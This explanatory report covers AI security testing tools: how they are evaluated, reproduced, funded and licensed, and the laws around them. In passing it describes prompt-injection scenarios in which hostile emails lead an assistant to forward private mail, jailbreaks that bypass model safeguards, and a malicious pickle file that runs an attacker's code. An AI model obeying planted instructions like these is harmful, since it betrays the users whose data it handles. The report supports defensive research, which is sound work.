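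The suite should also include harmless tasks. Jia and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms for detectors and, for other defences, how well the model performs ordinary tasks such as summarising text.

Developers can also use a fixed suite for regression testing, which means checking that an update hasn't made a system less secure. Suppose the email assistant obeyed 4 of 200 hostile emails last week and obeys 24 after an update. The developer should find out what went wrong, even if neither figure predicts how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The suite and its settings have to stay the same for this comparison to work.

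Finally, a fixed suite can set a minimum standard before more expensive tests begin. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. Skilled people are still valuable testers, and their time would be wasted on a defence that a ready-made script can break. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

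## How is the code released and maintained?

Researchers usually publish attack and defence code with a single paper and have little reason to maintain it afterwards. In one study of machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences, fewer than half of the released packages ran. Conferences have since tightened their rules. Maintained toolkits can last longer, but only while someone funds the work.

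### What conferences check

Researchers call the code, data and scripts behind a paper its artifact. In artifact evaluation, a committee of volunteers tries to use the artifact and can award three badges:

| Badge | What the committee has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | Anyone can download the artifact |
| Artifacts Functional | It has instructions, matches the paper, is complete and runs |
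| Results Reproduced | The committee used it to obtain the paper's main results |

Two applied security conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced these committees in 2017. USENIX Security followed in 2020. It is one of the field's four leading conferences, along with ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS. At first, the only consequence of skipping the evaluation was that a paper received no badges.

USENIX Security made sharing artifacts such as code the default with its 2025 edition, according to its *Artifact Evaluation*. Under the current rules, published for the 2027 conference, each paper needs an appendix that lists its artifacts and explains how reviewers can get them. Researchers have three days after the paper deadline to upload their code, with names removed for anonymous review, and can't change it after that. If reviewers accept the paper, the researchers must publish everything that can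 be public, and the committee checks that they have. Checks on whether the code runs and reproduces the results remain optional.

The team may withhold some material for reasons such as licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied or "adversarial risk", which could cover a dangerous attack. Under USENIX's 2026 rules, reviewers judge the reason, and if they reject it, the authors must share the material or lose their place. Authors can put sensitive items in an archive with restricted access, but they must make everything else public. The team could therefore restrict access to the attack and still publish its test harness.

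The 2026 rules also require a permanent archive such as Zenodo. GitHub doesn't count, because a repository's owner can change or delete it at any time. IEEE has a similar rule for badges at its 2026 conference. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found 56 dead links to research code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. Some artifacts with the Available badge linked to empty GitHub repositories.

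The other leading conferences have moved in the same direction. The 2026 sample paper from ACM CCS includes an Open Science appendix. The NDSS 2026 committee evaluated 114 artifacts and found 112 available, 97 functional and 70 reproducible, according to secartifacts, a website that publishes evaluation results. Those figures exclude papers with no submitted artifact.

### How many artifacts run?

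The most detailed figures come from an earlier study by the same group. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 papers from the four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. All the papers involved training a machine-learning model, but in many the model was for an ordinary security task such as guessing passwords. The results therefore describe machine-learning code in security research generally, not only code for attacking or defending models.

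Only 298 of the papers (40%) came with code. The team tried to run all 298 artifacts, allowing up to an hour to fix problems and up to 10 hours to train a model. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The work took about eight person-years.

Adding up the results for each conference gives these totals:

| Outcome | Artifacts | Share of 298 |
|---|---|---|
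| Did not run | 166 | 56% |
| Ran and gave the same results | 59 | 20% |
| Ran and gave different results | 11 | 4% |
| Ran, but with missing settings, files or output | 66 | 22% |

Only 59 of the 744 papers, or about 8%, had public code that reproduced the published results. The time limits probably made this figure too low, since a user with more time could have fixed some of the code that failed. To offset this, the team kept the better result whenever two reviewers disagreed about an artifact.

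Only 28% of the artifacts ran without repairs. The most common problem was outdated or missing software packages. Instructions were often poor too, and 13% of the artifacts had a README file (the usual introduction to a project) that contained only a title. One artifact had more than 70 files with no explanation, and its authors had disabled the code in the main file. Another accompanied a paper that claimed better performance, but it printed only "DONE!". A third had excellent instructions but no data, and collecting the data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

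A reproducible number can also be wrong. If an attack returns the last image it tried instead of the best one, as PGD did in four libraries, it can give the same misleading score every time and so pass a reproducibility test.

#### 44% or 46%?

Later papers differ on the share of artifacts that ran. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) gives 44%, while *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) gives 46%.

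The original paper reports that 56% of the artifacts did not run and 44% did. The 46% figure does not appear in its text, but it probably comes from adding up the three groups in the table above that ran, which gives 136 of 298 artifacts. However, the table's total is 302, because the published counts for each conference add up to one more than its number of artifacts. If 166 of the 298 failed, only 132 ran, or 44%.

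One passage in the original gives 42%. It puts the share with missing settings, files or output at 18%, but the counts give 22%. Someone apparently subtracted the 4% with different results by mistake. The best figure to cite is 44%, since it matches the paper's main finding. The disagreement between 44% and 46% concerns only four artifacts.

### Does artifact evaluation help?

Artifact evaluation probably helps when the committee works with the authors to fix problems, but the evidence is limited. Later papers have also misreported the 2023 study. Keita and Homan cite it as showing that evaluation committees did not significantly improve the availability or functioning of artifacts, while Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite it as showing that evaluation improves success rates.

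Olszewski and colleagues tested only the availability of code, comparing the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 onwards. They shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a bigger difference. This happened in 6.8% of the shuffles (p = 0.068), so they concluded that the difference was not significant.

That comparison could have missed an effect of evaluation, because it grouped four leading conferences and only USENIX Security had an evaluation committee during those years. The other three would have diluted any improvement there. At USENIX Security, artifacts that went through evaluation ran more often than the rest, but the team had too few to test whether the difference was due to chance.

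The larger 2025 study, by Olszewski and colleagues, collected 2,009 papers published between 2013 and 2023 at four applied security conferences (ACSAC, WiSec, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P). Only ACSAC and WiSec had artifact evaluation committees. Of the 579 artifacts, 35% ran. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than unevaluated ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval was −18 to +27 points, so evaluation there could have helped, hurt or had no effect.

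ACSAC's evaluation lasted a month, and authors could fix and resubmit their artifacts several times, while WiSec's committee tried each artifact and told the authors the result. The chance to resubmit may explain ACSAC's better figures, but authors with tidy code may also have been more willing to submit it. A fair test would need to evaluate artifacts chosen at random.

A badge also describes an artifact only as it was on the day of the check. The 2025 study covered 22 artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec with the Results Reproduced badge. About two-thirds still ran, some after small repairs, and 24% did not. The rest needed special hardware or software. Similarly, in the 2023 study, the team could confirm the badges of 15 of 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022.

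Keita and Homan point out that the committee also doesn't confirm that the code produced the numbers in the paper, only that it can produce plausible results. An author could report figures from a different, luckier run. Keita and Homan propose that an independent service record each experiment and sign the record, so that the author can't alter it later. Runs made outside the service would still go unnoticed.

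Evaluation also takes a lot of volunteers' time. Heye and colleagues built an AI agent that installs and runs artifacts by itself, and tested it with the 2023 study's data. It ran 28% of the artifacts that people had been able to run, which would save the committee some work but leave it most of the work.

Even an artifact that works may not lead to further research. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet increased their reuse. They want artifacts that run on public research computers and that other teams can extend in new versions. Libraries such as Foolbox already partly meet this goal for attacks on machine-learning models.

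### Is research code safe to run?

Artifact evaluation does not normally include a security check. The instructions for one artifact in the 2025 study didn't mention that it switched off a standard protection against memory attacks on the user's computer and never switched it back on.

Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 artifacts from the four leading conferences, published between 2023 and 2025 and covering all of security research, including AI security. One scanner searched the code for risky patterns, and another looked for outside packages with known vulnerabilities. Together they produced 132,431 candidate findings, of which 75,851 concerned the code itself.

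A candidate finding is only a warning. The scanner might flag a dangerous function, for instance, that the program never calls. To see how many warnings mattered, the team took the 50 most widespread types and examined five examples of each, every one from a different artifact:

| Verdict | Findings | Share of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 138 | 55.2% |
| Bad practice, but no clear way to exploit it in current use | 102 | 40.8% |
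| Plausible risk if someone reuses the code | 10 | 4.0% |

The team called the last two groups "security-relevant". Together they contain 112 findings, or 44.8% of the sample. This figure isn't the share of artifacts that are insecure, and it can't be applied to all 132,431 warnings because the sample included only common types and gave each equal weight. The ten plausible risks, 4% of the sample, are the more worrying result.

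The team also built an agent to sort the warnings automatically. Its best version, which used Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the team 94.4% of the time on whether a warning was relevant. Labelling every warning a false alarm would have scored 55.2%. The same model scored 81.5% when it couldn't explore the rest of the repository, so much of the improvement came from seeing how the flagged code was used.

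#### Unsafe deserialisation

The most widespread type of warning was unsafe deserialisation, which the scanners flagged in 611 of the 1,388 artifacts (44%). This is a different measure from the 44.8% above.

Programs often save an object, such as a trained network, to a file (serialisation) and load it again later (deserialisation). A file in Python's *pickle* format can include instructions for rebuilding the object. Those instructions can run any code, so loading a pickle file is safe only if its source can be trusted.

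Rani and Rossow describe a program that checks whether a system has a certain property:

1. The user gives the program a file that describes the property.
2. The program processes the file and saves the result beside it as a pickle file, to save time on the next run.
3. On the next run, it loads the pickle file, then checks whether the description has changed.

Research groups often share such description files. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking one together with a malicious pickle file. When someone runs the program, it loads the pickle file as a saved result, which runs the attacker's code before the check takes place. An earlier check would help little, because the attacker supplies both files and can make them match.

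A second program in the study saved its results in the same way, but it chose the file's name itself and, in normal use, never loaded the file. The scanner gave both programs the same warning, although only the first was a plausible risk.

The problem is especially relevant to AI security because researchers constantly download trained models. PyTorch's usual loading function, torch.load, uses pickle. Promptfoo engineer Yash Chhabria recalls teams downloading models from public registries and loading them as if they were harmless data. He later built ModelAudit, a free scanner for model files. It checks more than 42 formats without loading the model, according to Sacra, an investment research company. Promptfoo reports no false alarms on thousands of real models, but this is its own measurement and doesn't show how many malicious files the scanner misses.

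Users can also run unfamiliar code on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data. Models can be shared in a file format that stores only numbers, so that loading them does not run unfamiliar code.

### What goes out of date

Code can stop being useful even if nobody edits it, because the software it depends on, the models it tests and the attacks that matter all change.

Machine-learning frameworks change quickly. The 2023 study found artifacts from as late as 2022 that needed TensorFlow 1, which Python's standard installer no longer offers. Some projects needed Python 2.7, which lost official support in January 2020. Authors can avoid much of this trouble by listing the exact version of every package. Olszewski and colleagues recommend this, along with a container, which packages a program together with the software it needs. Storing the finished container is safer than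 relying on a recipe that downloads packages each time it is built, because such recipes can also break, and several in the 2025 study no longer worked.

Tools for testing language models often send prompts to a company's servers. If the company changes its request format, the tool's maintainers have to update the tool. In garak, they can usually do this by changing only the generator, the component that connects to the model. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the old test exactly, even if a container preserves the testing software.

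A testing tool can run without errors and still be out of date, because developers train their models to resist known attacks. Someone has to keep adding new attacks and checking that the judges still recognise successful ones.

These changes matter less for some projects than for others, so a long gap since the last release is hard to interpret. A library of reference attacks can stay useful for years, since researchers may want the exact version that an earlier paper used, but a chatbot scanner left unchanged for two years would miss most of what attackers had learned since.

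The date of the last code change can be misleading, because the change may be just a spelling correction or a fix that users won't get until the next release. Before relying on a library, a tester should check whether it works with current frameworks and whether the maintainers answer bug reports.

### Who pays for the upkeep?

The main projects get their support in different ways:

| Source of support | Examples | Main weakness |
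|---|---|---|
| Research grants | CleverHans, Foolbox, secml | The money usually ends with the project |
| Foundation | ART, at LF AI & Data | A neutral home doesn't guarantee that anyone does the work |
| Company | garak (NVIDIA), PyRIT (Microsoft) | The company may change its priorities |
| Government institute | Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | Support depends on public budgets and policy |
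| Paid edition | Promptfoo, before its sale | The best features may go to paying customers |

Grants usually support new projects better than they support maintenance. Olszewski and colleagues note that after publication, funding often shifts to other work and the students who wrote the code leave. Maintenance rarely leads to a new paper, so academics get little credit for it. Olszewski and colleagues suggest that funding agencies identify useful artifacts early and direct their authors to programmes that help turn research into practical tools.

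A foundation protects a project from depending on one owner. IBM created ART, but because the Linux Foundation hosts it, other companies can contribute without giving their work to a competitor. If IBM lost interest, the foundation would still host ART, though the project might lose some of its most experienced developers.

Companies can pay full-time engineers to maintain a tool, and their own products give them a reason to keep it working. However, NVIDIA and Microsoft also develop language models, so garak and PyRIT may be used to test their owners' products. A government institute has no model to sell, so it is a more neutral owner, but a new government could change its task.

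Promptfoo offered a free tool alongside a paid edition for businesses, a model called open core. The free version runs on the user's own computer for basic testing. The company had raised $23.6 million from investors before its sale, including $18.4 million in a single round, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Investors expect to get their money back, usually through growth or a sale, so such funding makes a change of owner more likely.

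### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo in March 2026. By the founders' count, more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo and 130,000 were active each month. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the tool open source and to continue serving existing users and customers. The project later made more specific commitments. Its GitHub page in July 2026 included promises to keep the MIT licence, welcome outside contributions and continue supporting models from several companies.

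The public record since then fits those promises. In April 2026, the project's main page listed the MIT licence and the repository had 8,187 recorded code changes. A personal copy from August had the same Promptfoo licence notice and 8,699 changes. The 512 additional changes suggest that work continued at a steady pace, although the copy's owner may have made some of them. Five months is also a short time, and a new owner has good reason to avoid upsetting users at first.

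#### The conflict of interest

OpenAI now owns a tool that can make its products look better or worse than those of Anthropic, Google and other competitors. It could gain an advantage just by choosing which attacks the standard scan includes. Suppose attack X succeeds 30% of the time against OpenAI's model and 10% against a rival's, while attack Y does the reverse. If the scan includes only Y, OpenAI's model looks safer, even though all the code is correct.

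Timing could have a similar effect. If OpenAI's model developers see a new attack before its release, they can train their model to resist it. Competitors' models would then score worse until they caught up. Maintainers might also fix problems with OpenAI's models faster than problems with others because they work at the same company.

These are reasons for caution, not evidence that OpenAI has done any of this. The company also has reasons to keep the tool unbiased. It wants to find weaknesses in its own agents before attackers do, and businesses would have little use for a scanner they didn't trust. The purchase may give Promptfoo more money and better access to people who understand how the models work.

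#### What a fork can and can't do

People usually answer such worries by pointing out that the code is open. Anyone can read it to see which attacks it runs and how it evaluates the responses. If OpenAI changed the standard scan to favour its own models, the change would appear in the public history. If users lost confidence in OpenAI, they could start a fork, an independent project based on a copy of the code. The MIT licence allows this, and OpenAI can't withdraw the copies that people already have.

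A reader who inspects the code can spot a biased judge or a missing attack that other tools include, but can't see an attack that the maintainers chose not to write or find out who knew about a new attack before its release.

A fork also needs people to maintain it. Going by the change counts above, volunteers would have to review or replace more than 100 changes a month to keep up with the original. They could copy OpenAI's later improvements only while those stayed open source. They would have to do without the paid edition and persuade users to switch to a project with a different name.

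A simpler option for a company choosing between models is to run a second scanner with a different owner. Scanners often disagree about the same model, so a difference alone wouldn't prove bias, but it would give the company specific prompts and responses to check by hand.

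## What do licences and laws allow?

Nearly all the main tools have licences that let anyone use them for any purpose, including attacking someone else's system. Criminal law still prohibits such attacks. Licences matter most to people who want to copy attack code into another project or sell a product built on it.

### What each type of licence does

Copyright law gives the owner of code the exclusive rights to copy, change and distribute it. A licence lets other people do these things, usually with conditions.

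The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and the licence text in any copy. The UK AI Security Institute chose it for Inspect so that people working on AI anywhere could use the framework, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website about public-sector software. Easy reuse has also helped AgentDojo, which the US AI Safety Institute extended for a joint exercise with its British counterpart and which Inspect Evals now includes as a ready-made test for Inspect.

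Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedom but also deals with patents, which the MIT licence doesn't mention. Everyone who contributes code gives users a licence to any of their patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. If a company patents a way of generating prompt injections and then contributes code for it to garak, it can't later demand royalties from people who use that code. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent licence. The licence doesn't protect users against patent holders who never contributed.

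Both licences let a company build a closed product on the code. Many companies have built successful products on garak, according to Derczynski and colleagues.

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a copyleft licence. Anyone who distributes a changed version must provide the source code and use the same licence. The Affero version (AGPL) extends this to people who use a changed version over a network. Suppose a security firm improves a scanner and keeps the improvements to itself:

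| What the firm does with its version | Under the GPL | Under the AGPL |
|---|---|---|
| Tests its own email assistant | Owes nobody the code | Owes nobody the code |
| Lets customers use it through a website | Owes nobody the code | Must offer those customers the code |
| Sells copies | Must give buyers the code | Must give buyers the code |

Some owners release software under the AGPL and sell separate licences to users who don't want to follow its terms. CyberStrike, an AI-driven hacking tool, is available under the AGPL or under a commercial licence from its owner. SourcePulse's *CyberStrike by CyberStrikeus* describes the AGPL version as free for personal and open-source use, but the AGPL also permits commercial use. A business would pay for the commercial licence mainly to avoid sharing its changes.

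Source-available licences let people read the code but limit its use. OpenHunterAI, an AI security project from 2026, uses the *PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0* (2019), listed in SPDX's catalogue, which allows only non-commercial use. A student could use the code for a hobby project, but a consultant couldn't use it to test a client's chatbot for a fee. The licence treats universities, charities and government institutions as non-commercial, even if a company funds their work.

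Responsible-AI licences, often called RAIL, permit commercial use but list forbidden purposes, such as breaking the law or harassing people. Anyone who passes the material on must impose the same restrictions. The licences are meant mainly for trained models, though some versions also cover code.

### Which licences the current tools use

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools, with licences read from GitHub on 9 November 2026. Nine are permissive:

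| Licence | Tools | Conditions for distributing a changed version |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | PyRIT, Promptfoo, Inspect, AgentDojo | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | garak, Giskard, A.I.G, DeepTeam, FuzzyAI | Keep the notices and mark the files that changed |
| GPL-3.0 | promptmap | Provide the source code and use the same licence |

Promptmap scans a single application for prompt injection. A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent, tests AI agents and looks for known weaknesses in the software around them.

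GitHub identifies a project's licence from its main licence file, so the table doesn't show whether a folder inside the project has different terms. Anyone who copies only one attack should check for separate licence terms at the top of the attack's file and in the folder that contains it.

A licence also doesn't cover the price of a connected service. Agent Security Index reports that Promptfoo's free edition covers up to 10,000 probes a month. The MIT licence contains no such limit and would let users remove one from their own copy, so in practice the company can enforce a cap only on people who rely on its servers.

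### Can an MIT library include someone else's attack?

Suppose the maintainers of an MIT-licensed attack library want to add a new attack from a research paper. What they may do with the published code depends on its licence:

| Licence of the attack code | May the library include a copy? |
|---|---|
| MIT | Yes, with the original notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes, but that code keeps its Apache terms |
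| GPL | Yes, if they release the combined library under the GPL |
| AGPL | Yes, if the combined library meets the AGPL's terms |
| Non-commercial | Yes, but the package is no longer open source as a whole |
| Responsible-AI | Usually, but users must accept the restrictions on that part |
| None | No, unless the copyright owner agrees |

#### If the attack is under the GPL

The maintainers could move the whole library to the GPL. The older code would still be available on its own under MIT, but a company couldn't put the combined library in a closed product. Many companies would therefore stop using it, which is a lot to lose for one attack.

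They could instead offer the attack as a separate program. The library would save the images to a file, the GPL program would attack them and save the results, and the library would read those back. An optional plug-in that runs inside the library is riskier. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers a plug-in and its host to be a single program if they work closely together, but few courts have ruled on the question.

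The maintainers could also ask the authors for a second licence. Everyone who owns part of the code has to agree, and that may include outside contributors or a university.

Finally, the maintainers could rewrite the attack from the paper. Copyright protects the code but not the method, although a patent might cover the method. Ideally, the programmer wouldn't have read the original code, which makes it easier to show that the new version isn't a copy. The new version may give different results, so the maintainers should run both versions on the same images before giving the new one the same name.

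If an AI agent consults the original code while reproducing an attack, its version could still count as an adaptation of that code, even if no line is identical. Fang and colleagues' agents, for example, had access to the original code for most of the attacks they reproduced.

The Free Software Foundation accepts Apache 2.0 code in projects under version 3 of the GPL, but considers Apache 2.0 incompatible with version 2. The developers of promptmap, which is under version 3, could therefore copy a probe from garak, which is under Apache 2.0. But garak's developers couldn't copy promptmap's code into garak and keep the whole package under Apache 2.0.

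#### If the attack has no licence

Users legally have fewer rights to code without a licence than to code under the GPL, although many researchers assume that anyone may use code they have put on a public website. GitHub's terms let other users view a public repository and fork it on GitHub, but they don't let the maintainers of a shared library add the code to it and distribute it.

The easiest solution is to ask the authors to add a licence, since many have forgotten to. If they don't reply, the maintainers can link to the repository or reimplement the attack from the paper. The maintainers shouldn't add an MIT notice to the original code, because only the copyright owner can license it.

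### One project can have several licences

An attack project often contains code, a dataset of harmful requests and a trained model that judges the responses. Each may have a different owner and terms. *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses* (Gupta, 2025), a guide to models on the Hugging Face website, explains that a model's licence can determine whether researchers may publish a modified version or later sell what they built.

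Licences for model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) often depend on the size of the user's business. IntuitionLabs, a software company, compares several:

| Model | Size limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 700 million monthly users | The company must ask Meta for a licence |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 100 million monthly users | The company must ask Alibaba for a licence |
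| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The company must credit the model |

Meta counts users in the month before it released Llama 4, so a company that grew past the limit later would not need to ask.

Suppose a team publishes a scanner under the MIT licence and includes a judge based on Llama 4. A small company could use both. A very large company could use the scanner but might need Meta's permission to use the judge. If it used a different judge instead, its results would no longer be comparable with the team's.

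A dataset of jailbreaks may include text copied from forums, where each writer owns the copyright in their own post. The team releasing the dataset can't license rights it doesn't have, so an MIT notice on the repository doesn't necessarily cover those prompts. Tests of whether a model reproduces books or song lyrics raise a similar problem, which testers can reduce by distributing hashes instead of the passages, as HarmBench does.

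A project's licensing is clearer when its maintainers list the licence for each part separately. Two licences that cover the same part can conflict. For example, users of ccBT, a small BitTorrent project unrelated to AI security, must comply with both the GPL and a responsible-AI licence. The GPL lets people use the software for any purpose and doesn't allow anyone who passes it on to add restrictions, while the responsible-AI licence forbids certain uses. The owners can release their own code on any terms, but someone who wants to share a modified copy may be unable to satisfy both licences.

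### Can a licence prevent misuse?

A licence is unlikely to stop a criminal. To enforce a ban on illegal attacks, the code's owner would have to discover the attack, prove that it used their code, identify the attacker and sue in a court with power over them. Criminals already hide their identity because they could go to prison for the attack itself, and the chance of a copyright lawsuit adds very little deterrence.

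A licence that restricts how code may be used also does not meet the Open Source Definition. Some companies and software archives accept only approved open-source licences, so a restriction may deter users who follow licence terms without affecting those who ignore them.

The choice of restriction also matters. OpenHunterAI's non-commercial licence excludes consultants who want to protect clients, but it permits use by government institutions without excluding their hackers. A ban on "harm" would be closer to the real concern, but people would have to guess what it covers. For example, a test that makes a company's chatbot look bad harms the company, even if it protects the public.

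Such clauses may still be worth including, because some misuse comes from registered businesses with assets and lawyers, such as a firm that sells software for secretly monitoring a partner's phone. Such a business can be sued, and its customers or investors may object if it breaks a licence. The code's owner could also ask a hosting site to remove a copy on copyright grounds, without proving a crime.

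A restriction can also cover conduct that is legal but that the authors consider wrong. And if the authors would otherwise keep the code private, a restricted release gives defenders access they would not have had. These arguments are strongest for finished products and hosted services, where somebody can see who the user is. They are much weaker for a short attack script, because an attacker can read the method and write a new script without copying the code.

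### Laws against hacking tools

Many countries make it a crime to supply tools for computer crime, even if nobody uses them. The main treaty is the Budapest Convention of 2001, and the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) contains its text. Article 6 requires member countries to punish making, selling or distributing a program if all these conditions hold:

- the person acts intentionally and without right
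- the program's primary purpose is to commit one of four offences: illegal access, illegal interception, interfering with data or interfering with a computer system
- the person intends someone to use it for one of those offences

Possessing such a program with the same intent is also an offence. The article doesn't apply if the purpose isn't criminal, such as authorised testing or protecting a computer system. Under the treaty, each country has to pass its own law to make these acts crimes. Countries may opt out of most of Article 6, but not of the ban on selling or distributing stolen passwords and access codes.

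Germany and the UK both have laws on tools for computer crime, but these differ in important ways. Section 202c of the German criminal code covers people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs for that purpose. The British rules are in section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*.

| | Budapest Convention | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Programs designed or adapted mainly for computer crime, and passwords | Programs whose purpose is certain computer crimes, and passwords | Any article, including any program or electronic data |
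| State of mind | Intends criminal use | Is preparing a crime | Intends criminal use or, if supplying the tool, believes it likely |
| Exception for testing | In the text | Not in the text, but a court has read the law narrowly | Not in the text |
| Maximum prison term | Left to each country | Two years | Two years |

The German law worried security professionals when it took effect in 2007, because they use many of the same programs as criminals. Several of them complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed their complaints in 2009 but said that the law doesn't cover a program merely because it could be used for a crime. Its developer must have intended the criminal purpose, and that purpose must show in the program itself or in how the developer sells it. The law therefore shouldn't cover a general scanner such as garak, but it might cover a program advertised as a way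 into other people's mailboxes.

British law goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that it is "likely to be used" for a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. The section also covers "data", which could include a file of attack prompts that might not count as a program elsewhere.

A researcher could read this as a ban on publishing any effective attack, since someone among thousands of users will probably misuse it. British prosecutors have guidance that makes such prosecutions less likely, under which they consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime and whether many people use it legitimately. But the guidance isn't a legal exception, so a small project with few known users has less protection than a famous one.

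Suppose a researcher publishes a program that hides instructions in emails and measures whether an assistant forwards private mail. She built it to test her own assistant, and other developers use it to test theirs. She has no criminal purpose, so Article 6 wouldn't apply and the German law probably wouldn't either. In the UK, her documentation and the program's legitimate users would help show that she didn't think criminal use was likely. But if a man tells her that he wants to read his former partner's mail and she sends him the program, she has good reason to expect a crime, even if she hopes he will change his mind.

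These laws don't cover everything researchers call an attack. Changing a photograph to fool a classifier on one's own computer involves no illegal access or interference. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account may break the provider's terms, but it is much less clear that they have accessed a computer without permission. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward a stranger's mail looks much more like an ordinary computer crime, because the stranger never agreed to it.

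### US export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict sending certain software and technical information to other countries or to foreign citizens. Software that anyone can download from the internet generally counts as published, and the regulations don't cover published software, except for some encryption code. An attack library on a public website therefore doesn't normally need an export licence.

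Under this rule, software counts as published only if its owner lets people share it further without restriction. Researchers who put a dangerous attack in a private archive and check who may download it can't rely on the rule, even though this may be more careful than posting the attack openly. They have to check whether the code belongs to a controlled category before giving it to a foreign colleague.

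Most attacks on machine-learning models probably don't fall under any export-control category. The closest category covers software for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. It was written for conventional hacking, so a program that perturbs photographs doesn't fit, but an AI-driven tool that breaks into servers might. Separate sanctions rules can also forbid helping particular people or countries, and a developer who has published the code may still be barred from giving them private support.

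### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. It concerns weaknesses in the product itself, not those a scanner finds in other systems. A flaw in garak that let a malicious model take over the tester's computer would be the kind of problem the law is about.

Manufacturers have the heaviest duties, including providing security updates and reporting serious problems. Someone who publishes free code and doesn't make money from it usually isn't a manufacturer. A company that sells a scanner is a manufacturer even if it built the scanner from open-source parts, so it can't pass responsibility to the volunteers who wrote those parts.

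The law has a lighter set of duties for an *open-source software steward*, an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must:

- have a written security policy that covers how developers handle weaknesses
- cooperate with the authorities when they ask about a security risk
- report weaknesses that attackers are already using, if it takes part in developing the software
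- report serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for development

The foundation that hosts the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) appears to be a steward under the act, while a student who posts the code for one paper does not. Stewards can't be fined under the act, so even a small foundation faces more paperwork than financial risk.

Most of the law, including the article on stewards, applies from December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties began in September 2026. When attackers are using a serious weakness, manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Volunteers may struggle to meet these deadlines, which gives companies that depend on a library another reason to help maintain it.

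### What GitHub will host

GitHub's policy allows code for studying security weaknesses, malware and exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness). GitHub recognises that the same code can help attackers and defenders, and assumes that people publish it for good reasons. Users may not run an attack from GitHub, for example by using a repository to deliver malware to victims or send commands to infected computers.

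GitHub clarified these rules in 2021, after it removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server while criminals were attacking companies through the same weakness. Microsoft owns GitHub, so to some researchers the removal looked like special treatment for a Microsoft product. Under the revised policy, GitHub may restrict a project in rare cases of widespread abuse, if an active attack depends on the copy on GitHub. It prefers to require people to sign in to see the code, and removes the project completely only as a last resort.

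GitHub's policy asks publishers to describe any potentially harmful content in the project's README and to give a contact address for security problems. For attack libraries, a clear description can stop someone from running dangerous code by accident, and a contact address lets GitHub discuss a complaint with the publisher before blocking the project.

A host's permission isn't a defence in court, and other hosts can make different rules. A project that keeps a second copy in a permanent archive should check that archive's policy as well.

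### AI providers' terms and safe harbours

A testing tool's licence does not give permission to test anyone's model. OpenAI, for example, owns the testing tool Promptfoo and also runs a testing service. Customers of the service may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test, according to OpenAI's *Red teaming*. They also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to analyse or report weaknesses in open-source or third-party code.

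That second rule can apply even if the code's own licence lets anyone study it. A researcher who wants to examine another team's MIT-licensed library would need OpenAI's permission, even though the library's owner has already agreed through the licence. The same page directs people to Promptfoo for open-source testing, and Promptfoo's MIT licence has no such rule. But if someone uses Promptfoo to send jailbreaks to another company's chatbot, that company's terms still apply.

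Those terms often forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which is what a jailbreak does. The usual penalty is losing the account, so a researcher can lose access to the model in the middle of a study and be unable to repeat the tests.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. For AI research, the company needs to promise both not to sue and not to close the researcher's account for the test. A promise about lawsuits alone gives limited help to someone whose work depends on the account. Many companies offer safe harbours for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' passwords. Researchers have to check whether the promise also covers jailbreaks, whether they may publish the results and whether they have to ask first.

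A company can make promises only for itself, so a full test of the email assistant might need agreement from the model's provider, the assistant's developer and the mailbox's owner. The researcher can lose their account if the provider hasn't agreed to the test, and may be committing a crime if the mailbox's owner hasn't, even if the other parties have.

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must aim to find or fix security flaws and take care to avoid harming people. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives racist answers, because racist answers aren't a security flaw in the usual sense.

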